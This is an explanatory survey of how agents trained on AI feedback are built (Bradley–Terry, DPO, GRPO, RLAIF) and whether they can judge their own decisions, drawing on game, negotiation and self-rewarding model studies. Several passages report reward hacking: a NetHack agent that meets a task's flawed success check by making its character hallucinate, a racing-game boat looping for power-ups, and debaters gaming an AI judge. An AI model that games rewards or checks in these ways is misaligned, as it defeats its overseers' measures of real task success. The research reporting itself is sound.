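# Can agents trained on AI feedback judge their own decisions accurately?

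## What does it mean for an agent to judge its own decisions?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as winning a card game, agreeing a price with a seller or repairing a faulty program. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The agent observes the state of the game, reasons about it using what it has stored in memory, and acts. The action changes the game, and the loop starts again. Games suit this kind of research because they are safe, repeatable and range from very simple to very hard.

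Developers train these agents partly through feedback on what they do. At first, this feedback came mostly from people, who compared two outputs and marked the better one. Now another AI often does the marking, and sometimes a model marks its own work. Preferences, scores and comments from an AI are called AI feedback when developers use them for training. An agent trained on AI feedback has partly learned another system's standards for good decisions. Whether it can then judge its own decisions is a separate question, and an ambiguous one, because "judging" covers several skills and a good decision can still turn out badly.

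### From one preference to a trained model

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. A policy is a rule that assigns each possible action a probability in each situation, and a reward is a number that measures how good the action was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that for a language model, the prompt $x$ is the situation and the response $y$ is the action. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is then the model itself. In a full reinforcement learning problem, the aim is to maximise reward over a whole series of actions. Much preference training instead treats each prompt as a self-contained problem, which suits answering a question better than playing a game with many moves.

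Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The second answer is the preferred one, so it becomes $y_w$ (for "winner") and the Zuma answer becomes $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns labels like this into numbers. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

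$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a language model does the labelling. It reads both responses, and the probabilities it gives to the answers "1" and "2" become the label. The order of the responses can influence the model's choice, so the researchers run every comparison in both orders and average the results. If the model gives the Ramaphosa answer a 90% probability in one order and 70% in the other, the label is 80% to 20%.

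This label trains a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score. If the reward model initially gives both answers the same score, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a 50% preference. The label is 80%, so training widens the gap between the scores. If this were the only pair, the prediction would match the label once the preferred answer scored about 1.39 points higher. In practice, training fits the same parameters to thousands of pairs at once, so no pair gets exactly the gap that would match its label.

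The last step updates the policy. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training began with:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy may start producing outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores mean little.

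The Bradley–Terry formula predicts preferences from the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. A preference label records that one action beat another, but it doesn't show whether both were excellent or both were hopeless. This matters for self-judgement because an agent could learn from a million such labels without receiving any information about how often it succeeds.

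Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets from the pair to the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the penalised objective above so that the policy defines its own reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. This measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. Putting $\hat r$ into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a quantity that training can minimise directly:

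$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the Ramaphosa answer and halving that of the Zuma answer raises the model's implied preference only from 50% to about 53%, so this pair keeps nearly all of its weight in the next update.

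Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, works from scores and needs no pairs. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets out, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ becomes an "advantage" relative to the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf r)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf r)}$$

If one attempt in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so the group provides no information about which attempt to favour. The rewards may come from a reward model, as in *DeepSeekMath*, or they may be outcome rewards, which come from a checkable result such as a won game or a passed test.

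Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, specifies where the reward comes from but not how the model is updated. An AI's judgments can train a reward model, as in the example above. Lee and colleagues also propose a direct version, in which an AI judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs) rates each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, then rescaled. This avoids a problem with reward models, which learn from the early policy's responses and become less accurate as the policy changes. DPO can also learn from AI-labelled pairs, without a reinforcement learning step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as Liu and colleagues' survey, describes how AI feedback began with pairwise preferences and later spread to scoring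 against written rubrics for tasks without checkable answers. A model can also label its own outputs, learn from the labels and repeat the cycle.

The main attraction of AI feedback is that it is cheap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback: the agent is trained toward one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots. If the agent later judges its own decisions by the same standards, it may well share those blind spots.

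### Choosing, checking and forecasting

Self-evaluation is a model's judgement of its own action, output or chance of success. For example, an agent told to buy a particular used car for no more than $8,000 has to make at least three kinds of judgement. Being good at one does not guarantee being good at the others.

A bargaining agent must choose between actions, such as offering $6,500 now or waiting for the seller to name a price. Preference pairs train this kind of comparison fairly directly. But the agent can pick the better action and still get a bad deal, since both actions may be bad.

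After an agent signs a contract for a car, it can judge that decision by checking whether the price stayed within the limit and the car matched the description. This check requires an absolute standard, whereas choosing between options only requires comparing them. Checking is also much easier when the judge can see the correct answer. A judge that can't is called reference-free, and an agent checking its own work is usually in that position.

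Before or during the bargaining, the agent can forecast whether it will get the car within its budget. For this it needs a view of its own ability, of what the seller is likely to do, and of events that neither side controls. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write the forecast as a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal I)$$

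Here $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ is the task and $\mathcal I$ is the information available at the time. At the start, $\mathcal I$ is little more than the task description. Midway it includes the steps so far, and at the end it includes the finished work, so forecasting becomes more like checking. In their set-up, a separate agent makes the estimate, built on the same model as the agent that does the work. "Self" therefore refers to the shared model, and the agent making the estimate need not have done the task.

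Forecasting the outcome of a task also differs from judging the current step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that the final outcome is the better target for long tasks. Such tasks usually allow many routes to the goal, so several actions may be correct at the same moment. This makes it unclear whether a particular step was "the right one", although it is still clear whether the agent finally succeeded.

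### A good decision can lose

Suppose a poker player holds two queens. Her opponent bets $100, all he has left, before the dealer has put any shared cards on the table. From his past play she estimates that she will win four times in five if she matches the bet. Leaving aside any money already in the pot, matching it is worth

$$0.8 \times \$100 - 0.2 \times \$100 = \$60$$

on average, while folding is worth nothing. She matches it. He turns over two nines, a third nine arrives on the last card, and she loses $100.

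The call was right given what she knew, and she should make it again in the same position. Judging the decision more harshly because of the card that came afterwards is a mistake psychologists call outcome bias. That card doesn't show that her forecast was wrong either, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. It would take many such hands to find out whether her 80% was too high.

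An outcome reward has the same weakness when training uses only a few games. It counts this hand as a loss however well she played it. GRPO with a single reward at the end of each attempt has a further problem, because it gives every part of the attempt the same advantage. If a player makes nineteen sound moves and one blunder, and loses, training makes all twenty moves less likely. Over enough games, luck averages out and sound moves appear in more wins than losses, but this can take a large number of games. An AI judge that reads the player's reasoning could in principle grade the decision regardless of the last card, but its accuracy would be limited by its own understanding of poker.

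Chance matters much less in mathematics and programming than in poker, and a proof is either valid or it isn't. This makes both fields convenient for studying self-evaluation. However, an agent judges itself badly if it treats every loss as proof of a bad decision or attributes every loss to luck, and a test on mathematics problems would have trouble detecting either error.

### Measuring self-judgement

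Because one result settles so little, researchers score forecasts in bulk. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the system is calibrated, about 80 of them should prove correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, one sorts $n$ forecasts into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

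$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to successes than to failures. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

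Calibration is easy to confuse with the ability to tell successes from failures. Suppose two agents each make ten decisions, and three of each agent's decisions succeed. Agent A forecasts a 30% chance of success every time, so its forecasts are calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same figure to describe calibration: about 30% of the cases with a prediction of 0.3 should come true. But Agent A's forecasts don't show which three decisions will work. Agent B forecasts 90% for each of its three successes and 80% for each of its seven failures. It ranks every success above every failure, but its forecasts average 83% when only 30% of its decisions succeed.

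| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (true rate 30%) | 30% | 83% |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.59 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| False-positive rate, accepting at 50% or more | 0% | 100% |

Agent B's ECE comes from two bins. In one, it forecasts 90% on three decisions and succeeds on all of them, a gap of 0.1. In the other, it forecasts 80% on seven decisions and fails on all of them, a gap of 0.8. The average gap, weighted by the number of decisions, is 0.59. With only two wide bins, all ten forecasts would fall in the same bin and the ECE would be 0.53, so the figure depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

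The Brier score is the average squared distance between each forecast $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so it is a useful summary, but it doesn't show which of the two is responsible for a poor result. Agent A scores 0.21. Agent B scores 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. An agent gets its best expected Brier score by stating the probability it actually believes, so some researchers use such scores as training rewards.

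When a judge must accept or reject each output, its false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. With a cut-off at 50%, Agent B accepts all seven failures. Agent A accepts none of them, but it also rejects all three successes, so a low false-positive rate alone doesn't show that an agent judges well. With a cut-off at 85%, Agent B judges all ten decisions correctly. Changing the cut-off doesn't help Agent A, because it can only accept all ten or reject all ten.

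Agent B's fault is therefore easier to fix. Guo and colleagues describe several ways to rescale a system's confidence using cases with known results, and this can be done without changing the order of Agent B's forecasts. Rescaling can't give Agent A a useful ranking, because its forecasts are all the same. Agent A's calibration also depends on its opponents. Against weaker ones it might win six times in ten, and its usual forecast of 30% would then be far too low.

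Which fault does more harm depends on the agent's job. An agent needs calibrated probabilities to decide how much to stake, and Agent B would bet heavily on seven losing hands. Choosing which decisions a person should review requires discrimination, so Agent A would be no help with that.

An agent can also get a high AUROC without judging its own progress well. Hathidara lists three reasons why forecasts might be higher during successful attempts than during failed ones: the task was easy, the attempt was going well, or the attempt was close to its end. Only the second requires the agent to recognize how well it is doing. A chess agent that forecasts a 90% chance of winning against beginners and 10% against grandmasters will have a high AUROC even if it never notices when it loses its queen. Testing whether an agent can judge its progress requires comparing forecasts from successful and failed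 attempts at the same task, ideally at the same stage.

### What a contest adds

Checking calibration normally requires many forecasts and their results. A two-player game without draws allows a quicker test, which doesn't require knowing who won or how hard the game was. Exactly one player wins, so the players' true chances of winning sum to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, apply this test by asking both debaters for their chances. If two players with the same information put their chances at 70% and 80%, the total is 150%, so at least one estimate is too high by 25 points or more.

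The test catches only some errors. Two players who both answer 50% pass it even if one is a heavy favourite, and so do two players who answer 80% and 20% the wrong way round. When players have hidden information, a total over 100% in a single game may not be a mistake, since two poker players can each hold a strong hand and reasonably put their chances above 50%. Over many hands, though, the totals for calibrated players must still average 100%, because every hand has one winner. Games between identical copies of a model allow a stricter check, because each copy's true chance before the start is 50% when averaged over the two sides.

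It also matters who decides the winner. In poker the rules do, but in a debate a judge does, so a debater that forecasts its chances is forecasting the judge's verdict. If that judge is an AI and its verdicts also supply the training reward, the agent may learn to win its verdicts in ways that have little to do with arguing well. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), reward hacking typically exploits something that the measure omits or gets wrong. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game spins in circles collecting power-ups and never follows the track.

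## How is AI feedback used to train agents that compete?

An AI can influence a competing agent's training by writing advice for the agent's prompt, comparing events so that a reward model learns which ones are good, or adjusting the credit that the agent gets for a finished game. The result of the game may also count, which limits how much an agent can gain from the AI's approval alone. There is no such limit when the AI's approval is the result, as when an agent learns to win over simulated customers and voters, earn high marks for conversation (as in SOTOPIA-π), or win debates before an AI judge.

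### Advice in the prompt

Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, had two language models haggle over a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game a critic, always the same model as the player it advised, read the transcript and gave that player three suggestions. The player began the next game with the old transcripts and the suggestions in its prompt, while its opponent started afresh. The models' weights never changed, so this was not training in the strict sense. "Self-play" in the title is also loose, because the opponent was always GPT-3.5 Turbo, whichever model received the advice.

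Several models available in May 2023 could not use the advice. Cohere's Command could not play the game properly. As a seller, it turned down $10 and then offered to accept $8. AI21's Jurassic-2 could play the game but did not respond to the critic's advice, and in one published example it sold for $11 both before and after receiving it. Claude Instant improved for one round at most. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 could keep improving over several rounds, although Claude 1.3 levelled off after about three when it played the buyer.

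In the main test for sellers, over 500 games, the critic's advice raised the average price from $16.26 to $17.03 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from $14.74 to $15.98 for Claude Instant and from $15.40 to $16.98 for Claude 1.3. Fu and colleagues also tried giving the seller three tips drawn at random from ten they had written themselves. These tips took no account of the game just played, yet they raised prices by similar amounts ($0.57, $1.59 and $1.49). The critic may therefore have helped mainly by reminding the player of standard bargaining tactics, so the higher prices are weak evidence that it could spot what had gone wrong in a particular game.

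Higher prices also came with more failed negotiations. A failed negotiation has no price, so the average price can rise while the seller's average profit falls. Suppose the balloon is worth $10 to the seller. Selling at $16 in 90% of games earns an average profit of $5.40, but selling at $17 in 70% of games earns only $4.90. (These success rates are invented for illustration.) An agent deciding how hard to push needs a reasonable forecast of whether the other side will walk away, and the agents in the study were not asked for one.

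A fourth model read the conversation and decided whether the players had reached a deal, so even the result depended partly on an AI. This model recognised deals more reliably than failed negotiations, so the researchers added corrected examples to its prompt until it was right about 90% of the time.

### A reward learned from an AI's preferences

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) used an AI's feedback to update an agent's weights. The agent plays NetHack, a single-player video game in which a character explores a randomly generated dungeon, collects items and fights monsters. The agent doesn't have to anticipate a rival player's moves, so the results may not carry over to competitive games.

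Motif has three steps:

1. Llama 2 70B, a language model, compares pairs of short messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens." It picks the one it prefers, or neither. It sees only the messages, not the screen or the agent's actions.
2. A reward model learns to score messages from these preferences, using the Bradley–Terry formula. A verdict of "neither" pulls the two scores together.
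3. A separate agent learns to play by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward. Scores below a threshold count as zero, and a message earns less each time it recurs within a game, which discourages the agent from repeating one favourite event.

The researchers could use this reward alone or add the game's own reward to it. With the AI's preferences alone, the agent reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards raised the score further. This is probably because the preferences rewarded useful actions before they earned points. Opening a door, for example, earns no points but often leads to events that do, and the language model had learned enough common sense about such games to favour it. The agent trained on the score hurried down into the dungeon, where the monsters are more dangerous, while the agent trained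 on preferences killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. On a task that required reaching the third level, the agent succeeded more often as the labelling model grew from 7 billion to 13 billion to 70 billion parameters.

An agent trained on the two rewards combined completed a harder task, finding a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon, in about 30% of attempts. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, kill the mould and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. The agent then approached monsters without attacking them until one happened to look like the oracle, and the software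 then recorded the task as complete.

The fault was in the software's test for success, not in Llama 2's preferences. Yet an agent trained on the game's reward alone never found the trick. The preferences gave the agent the survival skills it needed to reach the loophole in the game's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce sensible behaviour can fail to do so when added together. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led to different preferences, and the resulting agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. An agent that learned to forecast its success from the original task's records would have become confident of success after eating a mould.

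### Game results, with and without an AI's scores

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, left AI judges out of the reward altogether. One language model plays both sides of three small games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a poker game with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade resources that they value differently. A win earns +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Because the first player often has an advantage, SPIRAL keeps a running average result $b_{G,p}$ for each game $G$ and role $p$, and subtracts it from the result $R_p$:

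$$A_{\text{game}} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

If the first player averages +0.3, a win in that role has an advantage of 0.7 and a loss −1.3. The second player averages −0.3, so a win in that role has an advantage of 1.3 and a loss −0.7. Without this correction for each role's average, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning and answered with only a move.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept SPIRAL's games and added scores from GPT-4. Their aim was to favour reasoning that would also help outside games. A rule such as "king beats queen" is useful only in cards, whereas listing the possible cases and working out the expected value of each is useful in mathematics too. The new advantage is

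$$A_{\text{mod}} = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + \beta \cdot \psi$$

The transferability score $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract, well structured and principled the reasoning is, with weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. The evolution score $\psi$ runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens over the game (weight 0.35), adapts to the opponent (0.25) and stays coherent (0.40). The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.2.

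Suppose a player wins a game with $A_{\text{game}} = 1$. GPT-4 gives its reasoning full marks for abstraction and structure and half marks for principles, so $\varphi = 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.85$. It finds that the reasoning deepened and stayed coherent but did not adapt, so $\psi = 0.35 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.75$. The new advantage is $0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 1.00$, exactly what the player would have received without GPT-4. More extreme scores make a larger difference:

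| Result ($A_{\text{game}}$) | $\varphi$ | $\psi$ | $A_{\text{mod}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win (+1) | 1 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Win (+1) | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Loss (−1) | 1 | +1 | −0.8 |
| Loss (−1) | 0 | +1 | +0.2 |

Training makes the moves of a won game less likely in the second row and the moves of a lost game more likely in the last row. The AI's opinion can therefore outweigh the result, though only by a small amount. Oddly, the formula also penalizes a player who loses after reasoning abstractly more heavily than one who loses after relying on card players' folklore, because $\varphi$ shrinks the penalty for losing as well as the reward for winning.

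GPT-4 was grading the style of the reasoning, and its instructions did not ask whether the moves were good, so a high score didn't guarantee a good move. Feng and colleagues illustrate the formal analysis they wanted with a Kuhn Poker player who holds a jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet. The player puts the expected loss from folding at 0 chips and the risk of calling at 2. But folding loses the one chip the player staked at the start, which SPIRAL correctly counts in a similar calculation. Folding is still right, since a jack can't win, but the arithmetic that makes the passage look rigorous is wrong. To check the scores, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash regrade about 200 games, and the three models agreed substantially. This makes a quirk specific to GPT-4 less likely, but all three models could still share a bias toward formal language.

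STRATAGEM's main tests measure transfer to mathematics, general reasoning and code. STRATAGEM and SPIRAL were both trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, STRATAGEM scored 20% and its researchers' rerun of SPIRAL scored 10%, a difference of three problems. On AMC 2023, an easier contest, the scores were 60% and 45%. However, Liu and colleagues report much higher scores for SPIRAL, 19.7% on the AIME and 61.6% on the AMC, which are about level with STRATAGEM's. SPIRAL's published results are also better than the rerun's, and about level with STRATAGEM's, on three games that neither system had trained on. In Snake, for instance, STRATAGEM beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 35% of games, compared with 15% for the rerun and 32% in SPIRAL's paper.

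Removing part of the AI's contribution and changing nothing else is a better test of its effect. Without $\psi$, STRATAGEM's AIME score fell to 13.3% and its AMC score to 52.5%, but its code score hardly changed. GPT-4's scores may therefore have helped with competition mathematics. It is much less clear that they work better than well-run training on results alone, and the agent did not judge its own moves in any test.

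*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SPIRAL, instead used language models to write 26 new games. The models wrote the rules but could not edit the code that hands out rewards. A model from another family then wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the researchers discarded any game for which the two versions gave different results. AI therefore determines what the agent practises, but the winner depends on each game's rules.

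### Learning from match records

An agent can also learn from results without any change to its weights. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on a task that students at Tsinghua University face every year: write a program that plays a new game, test it against rivals and improve it. The study used 12 past games and 1,920 archived programs by human contestants. Each agent could play up to 128 test matches, with detailed replays, and submit its program up to 16 times for an official rating against all the human entries. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, finished first in six of the 12 games. No agent finished first in the other six, most of which have longer rules.

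The agent had to work out from replays which of its decisions were at fault, with no AI judge scoring anything. In *Dorado*, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, a model called GLM-5.3 found that its program was sending several heroes to the same mine, although extra miners there added nothing. It fixed that, then concentrated its upgrades on two heroes, and eventually rose from 41st place to 2nd. Yang and colleagues also ran GLM-5.3 on three games with only "win" or "no win" as feedback instead of replays. It did worse in all three, so the details in the replays were evidently useful.

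The agent's judgement of its own changes was unreliable. While working on *Dorado*, it tried a four-hero team, which ranked 46th, and separately a version that used one ability more freely, which ranked 43rd. Each time, it went back to its best version because of the new version's poor official rating. The final score also counts only an agent's best submission, so a bad revision uses up one of the 16 submissions but has no other effect. This rule is sensible for a competition, but it means an agent can do very well without being able to predict which of its changes will help.

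### Preferences in games with several players

Werewolf is harder to score than the games above because most of the play is talk. In the version that Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, used, two of seven players are secretly werewolves. Each night they eliminate someone, and each day the whole group discusses who the werewolves are and votes someone out. One villager, the Seer, can check a player's identity each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player. An earlier agent from the same group left the language model untouched and trained a small network to choose among its suggestions. The 2025 agent trains the language model itself, in a repeating cycle:

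1. The model plays against itself and proposes several different things to say at each turn.
2. An algorithm sorts these statements into a limited number of strategies, such as claiming to be the Seer.
3. A game solver plays the simplified game many times and estimates how well each strategy does.
4. The solver's estimates turn the proposed statements into preferred and rejected pairs, and the model learns from the pairs by DPO.

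The labels therefore come from a game solver, whose estimates draw on the results of simulated games. No AI judge reads the conversation and decides which remark was better. The solver tracks regret, a running total of how much better an action would have done than the current strategy. If claiming to be the Seer would win 60% of games and the current strategy wins 50%, that action's total rises by 0.1. Xu and colleagues write that they prefer statements with lower regret, but under their formula a high total means an action should be used more often. Either the sentence is a mistake or their code reverses the sign.

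The training changed how the agent played. In the first cycle, some of its werewolves gave themselves away. In later cycles, they instead posed as the Seer with invented findings or steered suspicion away from their partner. The final agent won more often than four existing Werewolf agents, both as a werewolf and as a villager.

DPO failed badly in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for 34 supply centres in Europe. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai et al., 2025) used the version without messages, where players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Each player's score was the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. A player with 10 centres, facing six rivals with 4 each, would score $100/196$, or 51%. Equally skilled players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

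| Training method | Score | Games won | Games ending in elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.2% | 0.7% | 61.1% |
| PPO | 23.4% | 20.2% | 34.4% |
| DipLLM | 29.3% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses the size of each reward. The model scored 9.9% before any fine-tuning in what appears to be the same match-up, so DPO seems to have made it worse. The preference labels came from the game's rewards, and the move followed by the larger reward was labeled as preferred. So the comparison is not evidence about AI judges, though it shows a problem that an AI judge would share.

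### Why one move is hard to label

Xu and colleagues blame the ambiguity of preferences when several players act at once and plans take many turns to pay off. A simplified example shows how this can mislead DPO. Suppose France can attack Germany or hold its position. If Italy joins in, the attack gains three supply centres, and if Italy stays out, it loses two. Holding changes nothing. France cannot see Italy's orders in advance, but Italy joins such attacks 45% of the time. On average the attack is worth

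$$0.45 \times 3 - 0.55 \times 2 = +0.25 \text{ centres}$$

so France should attack. But if each label comes from a single game, holding will be the preferred move 55% of the time. Preference pairs ignore the size of each gain or loss, so an agent trained on them learns to hold. A method that averages the rewards themselves learns to attack. And if Italy becomes slightly more cautious and joins only 35% of the time, the attack is worth −0.25 centres and holding really is better, although nothing about France's own position has changed.

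An AI judge comparing the two moves would have to predict what Italy was likely to do, so whether its label was right could depend on the opponents. Orders in Diplomacy also depend on each other, which makes it difficult to label one unit's order by itself. For example, an army that supports an attack achieves nothing if no unit makes that attack.

DipLLM's own method addresses both difficulties. A search algorithm estimates the value of a full set of orders by averaging over what the other players may do. The model then learns to choose orders one unit at a time, based on those it has already given, and higher-value examples carry more weight in training. The Werewolf agent's labels were also based on many simulated games, which may be why DPO worked there. This is a guess, because the two games differ in many other ways and Xu and colleagues report no experiment testing whether noisy labels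 caused the failure in Diplomacy.

Working out which moves deserve credit for a result, known as the credit assignment problem, is hard even with two players, and the methods handle it differently. SPIRAL gives all of a player's moves in a game the same advantage, as GRPO does with a single final reward. STRATAGEM adjusts that advantage but still applies one figure to the whole game. GAMESMITH adds an estimate of how good each position is, so a win from a poor position earns more credit than a win from a good one. Motif rewards individual events as they happen, so the agent gets feedback much more often, but the language model judges the event rather than the decision that led to it. If the agent makes a reckless attack and survives by luck, the message on the screen may look as good as it would after a sound decision.

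### Did anyone test the agents' judgement of their own moves?

| Study | Who supplies the feedback | Does the game's result count? | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, bargaining | AI critic | Not as a reward | Price, share of games with a deal |
| Klissarov and colleagues, NetHack | Llama 2 | Optional | Game score, tasks completed |
| Feng and colleagues, three small games | GPT-4 and the rules | Yes, scaled by GPT-4's score | Mathematics, reasoning, code, new games |
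| Liu and colleagues, the same games | The rules | It is the only reward | Mathematics, reasoning, new games |
| Li and colleagues, AI-written games | The rules | It is the only reward | Mathematics, knowledge, logic |
| Yang and colleagues, programming contest | Match results and replays | Yes | Rating against human programs |
| Xu and colleagues, Werewolf | Game solver | Through simulated games | Win rate, prediction accuracy |
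| Xu and colleagues, Diplomacy | Game rewards and search | Yes | Share of the board, wins |

None of these studies was designed to test whether a trained agent could judge its own moves. The programming contest comes closest, because an agent that can't find the faults in its program will struggle to improve it. But the researchers measured the finished program and did not ask the agent how good it expected each version to be. Only the first three studies in the table used an AI's opinions as feedback. One of those changed no weights and another involved no opponent, so STRATAGEM is the only one in which an AI judge's scores trained an agent on contests.

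Winning more games is poor evidence that an agent has become better at judging its own decisions. An agent could go from winning 20% of its games to winning 60% and still forecast a 90% chance of winning every time. Asking for forecasts would have taken little extra work. In SPIRAL, the model beat a slightly earlier version of itself in 51% to 52% of games throughout training, so the researchers knew that a calibrated player should have forecast roughly a 50% chance of winning before each game.

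## Does a model that learns from its own verdicts become a better judge?

When a model's own verdicts supply its training data, mistakes in judging affect what it learns next. Researchers who build such systems therefore have reason to test the verdicts as well as the answers, and several have done so. Their models usually have no opponent and answer questions, write stories, solve integrals or argue about moral dilemmas.

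A model that judges its own answers well picks good training examples, and training on them makes it a better model. Since the same model does the judging, it should also begin the next round as a better judge, and the hope is that each round will improve the next in this way. But learning to give better answers may not make the model better at judging them.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the loop using Llama 2 70B. One round has five steps:

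1. A separate model, which never changes, writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times and the scores are averaged.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preferred and rejected pair. If all four scores are equal, there is no pair.
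5. The model learns from the pairs by DPO, and the updated model starts the next round.

Before the loop began, the researchers trained the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had an earlier version of the model write scores and short justifications for answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people ranked several answers to the same prompt. They kept the judgments that agreed with the human rankings.

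Yuan and colleagues measured how often their model put two answers in the same order as people did. The model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs before training on human-ranked examples and 78.7% afterwards. One round of training on its own verdicts raised agreement to 80.4%, and a second round raised it to 81.7%. The human-ranked examples therefore added 13.6 points, and the model's own verdicts added 3.0. The test covered 541 answers to about 190 prompts, which probably makes about 500 pairs, so the 3.0-point gain comes to roughly 15 pairs.

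Even that gain may come partly from how agreement was scored. With a different judging prompt, the model agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs before it was given any judging examples. Guessing would give about 50%, so tied scores probably counted as disagreements. If so, a model could raise its agreement rate just by giving fewer tied scores.

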